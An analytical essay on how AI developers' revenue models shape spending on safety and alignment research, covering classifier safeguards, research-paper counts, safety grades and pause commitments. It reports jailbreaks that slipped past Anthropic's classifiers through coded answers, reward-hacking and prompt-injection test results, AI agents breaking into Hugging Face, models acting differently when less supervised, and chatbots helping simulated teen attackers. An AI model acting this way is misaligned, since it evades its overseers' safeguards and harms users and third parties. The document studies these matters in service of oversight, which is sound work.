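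However, a customer can protect itself without a better-aligned model. It can give the agent fewer permissions, require a manager to approve every payment above $1,000, or buy monitoring from another company. The National Law Review's *“Rogue” AI Agents* advises buyers to negotiate approval steps, activity logs, audit rights and a way to shut an agent down quickly. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security executives tell businesses not to rely on a developer's built-in safeguards. Arun Ramchandran, head of the engineering company QBurst, told Das and Aryan that most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now.

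This is sensible advice, but following it reduces the reward for alignment research. If a $1,000 limit makes a mediocre agent safe enough, the company has less reason to pay extra for an agent that wouldn't overspend without the limit. But external limits work less well as agents take on work that people can't easily check, so demand for better-aligned models may grow later.

Demand for continued testing seems more likely to last. In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026), seven technology leaders describe challenges for 2027, including agent permissions and changes to models. A company that retests its agent after every update will catch some regressions the developer missed, so the developer will want to find them first.

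### What customers can't see

Customers report failures that happen often in their own tasks, but they can miss rare ones. A hospital's trial, for example, would probably not catch an agent that misreads one note in 10,000. A developer could find the pattern by comparing millions of sessions, but many business customers use zero data retention, so their sessions can't be included.

Buyers also can't pay for a quality that their tests don't measure. A model that behaves well during a trial but differently when it has more access or less supervision gets the same trial results as a model that always behaves well, so both will sell equally well until something goes wrong. Developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's own checks before release did not reveal how seriously its models could misbehave. Research on detecting such differences would help customers, but they can't tell which developer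 does more of it.

Some risk arises before a model has any customers. A developer trains and tests its most capable models internally, often with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI acknowledges that a model could take harmful, unauthorized actions during development as well as after release. Revenue from agents can pay for protection during development, but customers don't ask for it in their contracts and wouldn't notice if it were missing. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

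## How much of this spending reaches research on catastrophic risk?

Businesses pay for some alignment research when they pay for reliable agents, but they have little reason to pay for other research on catastrophic risk. Revenue can still support this research. Leaders can spend general profits on it, and engineers can reuse methods developed for other purposes, so that product and safety budgets support the same work. The research can also improve a developer's reputation with staff, customers and governments, which is worth money. But earning revenue can also take resources from this research, because products need the same computers and many of the same people.

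Developers rarely publish safety budgets, so outsiders have to rely on company accounts, counts of published papers, and the history of individual projects and promises.

### Profits that leaders choose to spend

Anthropic has only recently had profits to spend. It lost $693 million on its operations in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. thezvi puts its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, at 11% in the third quarter. That works out to nearly $1.9 billion in adjusted operating profit, so about five days' worth would pay for a $100 million research program.

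Investors have supplied far more money than profits have. At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, having raised $141.1 billion in total. Revenue probably matters to research mostly because its fast growth persuades investors to put in so much money.

Anthropic's founders keep voting control until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. Until then, they can spend the money on research, and outside shareholders can't force them to fund or cut that research.

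Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $500 billion on computing, some of it over ten years, and it can't cancel most of those deals. If sales fell, it would still have to pay for them, and research that brings in no sales would be an obvious place to cut.

### What the companies publish

Published papers give some idea of what developers choose to study. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and a public research archive for papers on making AI systems less likely to cause large-scale accidents or be misused. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and sorted each into one topic by its title and abstract. They also judged whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product gave companies a reason to research each topic.

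| Topic | Papers | Would the research make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Yes, models follow requests much better |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, by helping engineers understand models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Yes, customers can use models for riskier work |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Somewhat, and some governments require tests |
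| Preventing models from seeking power | 3 | Some methods could make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes, models make up fewer answers |
| Safer alternatives to today's training methods | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Only by making models safe to use in more places |
| Building small misaligned models to study | 1 | Little |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Yes, as agents deal with one another |
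| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Only by making it possible to use such models |

The largest topic also has the clearest commercial value. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as a safety technique, and it later made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favor versions of this work that pay off quickly over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges.

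Commercial value doesn't fully explain the paper counts in the table. Honest models would be very useful to customers, yet there are three papers on honesty and 19 on interpretability, whose benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than business incentives. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, which doesn't match their total of 19, but on either count Anthropic wrote most of them, apparently because its leaders chose to fund research they care about.

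Companies may also keep their most useful findings secret. A method that makes models more honest could help a competitor, and a paper on blocking attacks could help attackers. The three honesty papers may therefore be a poor guide to how much honesty research companies did.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to build misaligned models for study, because the results could alarm the public and create legal liability. They thought Anthropic might continue anyway. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with a model that learned to cheat is research of this kind, as is OpenAI's similar work in 2025. Customers' complaints about agents that cheat may have made this research more attractive.

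### Few papers on products in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a pattern that seems to contradict the idea that revenue pulls research toward products. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Using keywords and an AI model, the researchers identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies.

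Each institution received credit for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, about 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release.

Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers, or 4%, dealt with the areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The share for universities was 6%. None of the papers on how models influence people's behavior covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing Character.AI.

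Developers publish fewer papers on how models perform in hospitals and banks than one would expect if they studied whatever their customers paid for. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publish evidence against its own product. They also attribute it to a common philosophy among AI researchers that treats the model itself as the main danger and prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. The second explanation suggests that some of the money is spent according to what researchers and leaders believe.

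However, the study doesn't show that companies neglect their products. Its definition of alignment includes making a model functional and helpful, so some of the papers it counts as alignment are also product research. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, but developers clearly spend a lot on both. People who review abuse reports or build age checks rarely write papers about that work, so paper counts overstate alignment's share of safety spending.

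The counts by subject also show some commercial influence.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company papers per 100 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 43 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 86 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and similar behavior | 16 | 6 | 38 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 31 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 25 |
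| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 |

Companies published about twice as much on accuracy as their overall output would predict, and about a third as much on misinformation. This fits the theory that developers attend more to harms to buyers than to harms to other people, though the numbers are small and depend on which keywords appear in a title or abstract.

Both studies end before the largest growth in revenue. Anthropic earned more than 40 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024. The counts therefore cover a period when AI development was funded mostly by investors or, at Google, Meta and Microsoft, by the companies' other businesses. Google DeepMind also published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep its findings from competitors, so later counts will be harder to interpret.

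### A weapons safeguard that became cheap

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how reuse can work. Anthropic developed them to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains the method. Staff write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. An AI model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, disguising some as an attacker might. Anthropic trains two more models on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off.

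The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Someone trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps, so a trick that works only once is much less useful. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for each report. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours in total. No jailbreak they reported produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on all ten test questions.

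That prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could hardly have sold it. The researchers then built a version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

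The 0.38-point increase represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, says it was not statistically significant. The figure applies only to the chemical-weapons constitution. With the constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved system wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that costs and refusals had limited the earlier system's use. Attackers had also found ways around it, such as getting Claude to answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the question. The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one that read the question and answer together, which was safer but cost about 50% more.

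The researchers then reduced the computing needed in two stages. First, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Later, they replaced the small classifier with a "probe", a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model already produces that activity when it writes its answer.

| Version | Extra computing | Refusals |
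|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Not comparable | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version for chemical weapons, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 points more than without it |
| Single classifier, an intermediate step | About 36%, by calculation | Set to 0.1% on a public set of conversations |
| Final version, 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% of traffic |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute overhead, but they measure it against an intermediate version whose overhead was 36%. A fortieth of that is 0.9%, which agrees with the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Compared with the 2025 system, overhead fell roughly 24-fold, which is still a large improvement.

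The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers checked real traffic without blocking any of it. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a jailbreak that consistently got highly detailed answers to every test question. Experts with automated tools had broken the previous version, though, so a better-resourced attacker might succeed.

### Who pays for the classifiers

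Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic spends $10 billion a year on computing to answer customers. The 2025 classifiers would add $2.37 billion if they covered every model, and the 2026 version would add about $100 million. Anthropic can raise prices to cover this cost or accept a lower profit. It wrote that the older classifiers made its models "more expensive to use", so customers seem to have paid at least part of the cost.

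With usage fees, a price increase spreads the cost of a safeguard across all customers, including a bank that never asks about chemistry. Subscribers on a fixed plan pay the same each month, so Anthropic has to absorb the cost, tighten usage limits or raise the subscription price. In each case, customers and shareholders pay for a safeguard that mostly protects other people.

The classifiers also sometimes block scientists' legitimate work. The 2025 version increased mistaken refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary ones. Under its safeguards plan, Anthropic lets some users work with models that these classifiers don't restrict.

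Customers' dislike of high prices and refusals probably influenced the second stage of this research, though customers did not start it. That pressure was useful because a developer under commercial pressure is much more likely to keep a safeguard that adds 1% to the cost of running a model than one that adds 24%, and can afford to put it on more models.

The method is also easy to reuse, because Anthropic can write a new constitution and train new classifiers on it. Business customers already value Claude's resistance to manipulation because it helps protect their secrets. Sharma and colleagues say the approach could cover misbehavior by the model as well as misuse by people. But a filter on harmful text doesn't show why a model would misbehave, so it can't replace alignment research.

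### What a reputation for safety can buy

A developer can also fund research to make a good impression, but different audiences notice different work. Customers noticed when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, so a developer has a commercial reason to make its models robust. Few customers follow interpretability research, but Delaney and colleagues think it helps with hiring because technical staff can recognize good work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and $35 billion in revenue over the year to September, or $6.6 million per employee, so its research could pay for itself if it attracts even a few excellent engineers.

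Governments are a third audience. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI-policy research organization GovAI, describes frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A developer that has already done the work these laws require can comply more cheaply than a competitor starting from nothing.

This incentive can distort research. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design safety tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass, so they can say their models passed. A project that reveals a new danger might do more good than another test that a model passes, but it could also scare customers and help a plaintiff prove negligence. Reassuring results therefore tend to be better for a company's reputation.

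### Competition for computers and people

Research costs a developer the most when its products sell well, because customers would pay for the same computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $1.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. If all its computers were busy, moving $100 million of computing from customers to research would cost about $180 million in sales. The loss could be higher, because the spending figure includes computers that train new models and bring in no immediate revenue.

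If Anthropic had more computers than its customers needed, researchers could use the spare ones at almost no extra cost, since the company would be paying for them anyway. A sales boom can therefore give a developer more money for research but leave its researchers with fewer computers.

One solution is to promise researchers a fixed share of resources in advance. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to its new Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Researchers used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2, were doing. This made interpretability faster because people no longer had to write each explanation.

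OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic and said he would continue working on AI-assisted safety research. Because researchers can continue their work elsewhere, a cut at one developer can overstate the loss to safety research as a whole. The closure doesn't prove that OpenAI moved the team's computing power to products, and some of the work may have continued elsewhere in the company.

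Even a pledge that a company keeps can become a smaller share of its computing power. If a developer promises 20% of the computing power it has today and its total doubles every year, the promised amount will be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. A promise of a share of future computing power would keep pace with growth but cost far more.

Pledges of computing power for alignment research are weakly enforced. A hospital can sue a developer that breaks a data contract, but it has no contract that guarantees computing power for alignment researchers. OpenAI's later spending on monitoring its models was easier to justify commercially, because monitoring protects the company from its own agents.

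### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy linked revenue more closely to research. According to GovAI, the company set capability levels for its models and the safeguards each level required. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

This policy gave Anthropic a financial reason to do the research early. In an invented example, if its next model would earn $1 billion a month and missing safeguards would delay it by three months, spending $500 million to have them ready on time would save a net $2.5 billion. The constitutional classifiers came out of this policy, so tying releases to safeguards seems to have had some practical effect.

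The incentive depended on Anthropic keeping its commitment, which the company changed in February 2026. Firstpost quoted it as saying that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when its models advanced faster than its safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review, with a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8.

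Anthropic's main argument, set out in the policy, was that if one developer paused and others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Responsible developers would also lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

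The argument against pausing is serious, because a developer that stops selling for a year may have to lay off the researchers it wanted to protect. But every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will pause. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described. A commitment to pause also matters most when pausing is expensive, which is when this argument is most tempting.

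*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Many of them now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. That loss of trust reduces the value of Anthropic's future promises to staff and governments, so the policy change also weakened reputation as an incentive to spend on safety.

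Anthropic similarly told investors in its October prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", The New Republic reports. Companies list almost every imaginable problem among their risk factors, so the sentence alone doesn't show that Anthropic has cut anything. It carries more weight alongside the company's business plan. According to thezvi, the plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Computers being used to test a new model's safety can't be used to build the next model at the same time.

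After dropping the commitment, Anthropic still paused some tests and training for several weeks when it discovered its models' break-ins. It has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its competitors do. But it won't slow its development of new models unless the rest of the industry does too, thezvi writes. Anthropic has therefore accepted a delay of weeks on its own, but not one that could put it behind its competitors.

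## Do developers with different revenue models differ in their safety work, and is revenue the reason?

Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, gets better safety ratings than any other large developer, while Meta, which earns nearly all of its money from advertising, gets much worse ratings. This fits Amodei's view that business customers give a developer better incentives than advertising does. But developers differ in many ways besides revenue, and the ratings partly measure what each developer chooses to publish.

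### What developers disclose

None of the seven large American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon) appears to have published a safety budget. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't seem to contain one. Accounts of the filing divide its costs by type, such as computing or personnel, and thezvi's close reading mentions no separate figure for safety. Anthropic spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026), but that total covers both safety researchers and salespeople.

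In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that would help the public follow AI development. The company disclosed that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI systems used about 12%.

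Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and about $18.8 billion over nine months. That leaves nearly $9.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $750 million a week. If all of it had gone to research, safety work's 6% would have been $45 million a week. Much of it went to answering customers, though. If half went to research, safety work would have used about $22 million a week, or roughly $1.2 billion a year.

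This estimate leaves out salaries. Safety researchers may also use less computing per person than the people who train new models, so 6% is a poor guide to the share of staff who work on safety. The estimate covers a single week, shortly before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, and doesn't show how much of the work concerned catastrophic risk.

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked nine developers how many technical employees worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams, such as OpenAI's "mechanistic interpretability" team, but didn't say how many people were in them.

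OpenAI's response included one large sum: the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. Some of this money will go to medicine, so it can't be counted as a safety budget. The company's $2 million grant program for research on AI and mental health received more than 1,000 applications, which left less than $2,000 per application.

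Google and Microsoft publish counts of tests and reviews instead, which show activity but not cost.

### Grades and a product test

Without budget figures, outsiders have to compare developers by their policies and products. The best-known comparison of policies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven experts graded nine developers from A to F in six areas, using evidence collected up to June 3. Each developer's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

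The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test AI chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old users in the US and Ireland, expressed interest in committing school shootings, knife attacks and other violence, and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots.

Eight of the chatbots helped the supposed attackers. Perplexity and Meta AI did so in almost every exchange, and Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. DeepSeek ended a conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users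 plan violent attacks, study finds*.

The table puts these results next to each developer's main source of revenue. A dash means that no figure is known.

| Developer | Main revenue source | Disclosed safety resources | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Violence test, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage fees from businesses | About 6% of research computing in one week | C+ | Claude mostly refused and discouraged attackers |
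| OpenAI | Roughly half businesses and half consumers, with some advertising | Monitoring costs equal to roughly 20% of the monitored models' computing | C | ChatGPT helped |
| Google | Search advertising | More than 350 exercises by one testing team in 2025 | C (Google DeepMind) | Gemini helped |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | Nearly 2,500 reviews of AI features in a year | Not graded | Copilot helped |
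| Meta | Advertising | Names of teams | D+ | Meta AI helped in almost every exchange |
| xAI | Subscriptions, API access and computer rental, within SpaceX | – | F | Not tested |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud services | – | Not graded | Not tested |

The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI disclose are not comparable. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing, while OpenAI's 20% is the cost of monitoring its models as a percentage of the cost of running them. A developer could rank higher than another on one measure and lower on the other.

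Companies that earn their revenue from businesses don't consistently get better grades and test results. Anthropic does best and Meta does badly on both, but several companies outside the table don't fit that pattern. Mistral, a French developer that sells mainly to businesses and governments, got the lowest score of the nine companies in the index, and Alibaba Cloud, which also sells to businesses, got a D−. Snap and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising, but in the violence test Snap's My AI usually refused and Meta AI almost never did. Perplexity had moved away from advertising and still did about as badly as Meta AI.

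### What the measures miss

A developer can raise its grade in the AI Safety Index without doing more safety work. Ten of the 37 indicators concern how openly a company shares information, including whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer this one, and its grade fell from D to F. That wasn't the only reason for the drop. The reviewers also criticized the sexualized images of minors that people had made with Grok and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

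Technical safety research counts for little in the index. It is one of four indicators in "existential safety", which is one of six areas. Reviewers could choose their own weights within an area, but if they weighted the indicators equally, research would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on research alone would then gain about 0.17 points on a four-point scale, roughly half the distance between a C and a C+.

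The leading developers also got similar grades for existential safety, with a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and a D for Google DeepMind. Anthropic is further ahead in governance, where it got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The index is therefore better evidence that Anthropic has stronger rules and publishes more than that it does more research on catastrophic risk.

The Future of Life Institute says it relies mainly on public information and can't check companies' claims. For instance, it couldn't assess spending to protect model weights from theft because companies rarely disclose it. Its evidence also predates the Fable 5 launch and the July break-ins. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns against treating the scores as proof of how safely a model performs in use.

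The violence test measures trust and safety work on only one kind of request, so a developer with no alignment researchers could do well after training its model on such conversations for a few weeks. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested versions that were on sale before March 2026, and developers have since replaced many of them.

Newer tests rank the developers differently. In December, the AI-safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 tests, many of them about agents, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In a reward-hacking test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's two leading models in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding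 within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

Businesses care about both reward hacking and prompt injection, so the theory predicts that developers with many business customers would do well on both tests. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the prediction on reward hacking. Google's success against prompt injection shows that a company with large advertising profits can do this work too, though Google also sells its models to businesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper, faster line, so its poor result may be due as much to its size as to Google's priorities.

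### Few companies and many explanations

Even perfect measures of safety work would not show whether revenue causes the differences between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI get the two highest grades in the index, and both earn a lot from businesses. But both also have founders who talked about catastrophic risk from the start, sell little except AI, are public benefit corporations and build some of the most capable models. Any of these could explain their grades. Isolating the effect of revenue would require two developers that differed in little else, such as Anthropic and an otherwise identical company funded by advertising.

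Founders' beliefs are probably the strongest rival explanation to revenue, because the people in control sometimes make safety decisions that their customers don't reward. Musk cut X's safety staff although this drove away advertisers, and Anthropic's founders funded interpretability research that few customers had asked for.

Legal form may matter because it protects founders' choices. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its trust can elect most of the board. But thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The index's grades are also circular evidence that legal form matters, because company structure is one of the indicators. Anthropic's charter would improve its grade even if it had no effect on spending.

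Company size and model capability also complicate the comparison. A large company can pay for safety work with profits from its other businesses, and a company with a very capable model has more dangers to study. A small developer whose model can't help with a cyberattack has less reason to hire people to prevent one, whoever its customers are.

Regulation affects many developers at once. According to The New Republic, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from 2027. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks. These companies make money in very different ways, so regulation explains the timing better than revenue does. The US government also ordered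 Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, citing national security, within days of the model's June launch, and later restricted OpenAI's Sol model.

### Anthropic's safety work came before its revenue

Business revenue can't have caused Anthropic's early safety work, which came before it. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it began as "a safety research lab". It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, when it earned only $41 million. Before it had many large customers, it also wrote most of the interpretability papers that the three leading developers published between 2022 and mid-2024.

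The causation may even run the other way, with safety work attracting business customers. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile by an investment firm, claims that Anthropic's legal structure and steady publication of safety research made it the default choice in finance, law, defense and health care. Salesforce's customers gave a similar reason for preferring Claude, though most of the buyers in Kahn's article chose it because it did their work better.

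Revenue that safety work attracts could still help sustain that work. Suppose a bank chose Claude partly for Anthropic's reputation. If Anthropic closed its interpretability team, the bank might eventually hear about it and reconsider. But if the team stopped growing while the rest of the company doubled in size, the bank would probably never know.

### OpenAI before and after 2026

Comparing a company with itself avoids some of these problems, because its history and founders stay the same while its sources of revenue change. OpenAI, for example, began selling advertising in February 2026, and by the middle of that year its revenue from business customers had caught up with its revenue from consumers.

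OpenAI's grade from the institute fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 index to a C in July 2026, after advertising began. This is weak evidence that advertising harmed OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI's July score was 2.28, just short of the 2.3 required for a C+, so its work may have changed very little. The institute had also added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. The lawsuits that the reviewers considered, such as the Raines', concern conversations from before ChatGPT had advertisements. Only four months of the evidence came after advertising began.

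Advertising's effect is clearer on the rules for ads themselves. OpenAI promised in January to keep ads away from health conversations, then loosened that rule in April, soon after it began earning money from ads. The comparison can't show whether advertising affected alignment research, because OpenAI has not published its alignment spending for either period.

OpenAI's most famous retreat from safety research was disbanding its Superalignment team in 2024. Advertising can't explain that decision, because the company didn't sell its first advertisement until almost two years later. Most of its revenue in 2024 came from consumers, so pressure to improve ChatGPT may have contributed, but disagreements among its leaders could also explain the decision.

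OpenAI greatly increased its safety work just after it turned towards business customers. During the summer and autumn of 2026 it expanded monitoring, moved staff to safety and security, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The theory predicts this from a company whose customers want reliable agents. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, states were suing it, and it was preparing to sell shares. Any of these would also have pushed it to do more safety work.

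Work that started before the break-in is more informative. OpenAI had been developing its instruction hierarchy, which makes models harder to manipulate, since 2024, when it was still mainly a consumer business. Business demand may have increased this work, but it probably didn't start it. A clearer sign that business demand drives spending would be a steady rise in reliability spending through early 2026, as business sales grew and before anyone knew about the break-in. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check.

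### Anthropic as it grew

Anthropic's revenue grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, but its grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index rose only from C to C+. It got the C in the first edition, in 2024, when the other five developers got D+ or lower, according to a forum post (*"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*) that quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It got a C+ in winter 2025 and again in July 2026.

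A steady grade doesn't mean that a company's safety spending is steady, because reviewers judge whether its precautions are adequate, and more capable models need better ones. If Anthropic spent ten times as much on safety while its models became much more dangerous, its grade could easily stay the same.

Anthropic's spending on safety has almost certainly grown in dollars, but safety's share of total spending may have fallen. The company's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety work used 12% of research computing in 2025 (an invented figure) and 6% in 2026, and research took the same share of all computing in both years, then spending on computing for safety would have nearly doubled while safety's share halved. Anthropic has published the share for only one week, so outsiders can't tell whether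 it has fallen.

Anthropic's promises are easier to compare over time. It committed to pause when it had little revenue to lose, and dropped that commitment in early 2026, when it was earning billions of dollars a quarter. This timing suggests that success made the promise too expensive to keep, but companies with very different revenue models have retreated too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Fear of falling behind competitors therefore explains the retreat better than any one source of revenue does.

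The same four companies also relaxed their earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave up a Pentagon contract over them. It could afford to refuse because its sales to other customers were growing, but that growth didn't require it to refuse.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), written the day after the company filed its prospectus, is similarly mixed. He credits Anthropic with good decisions "at substantial cost" and a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate and finds other decisions deeply disappointing. A month later, in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reported that the newly public company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it, who had supported it before it had many customers. If researchers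 from that movement become less willing to work there, Anthropic could have more money for alignment research but fewer of the people it most wants to hire.
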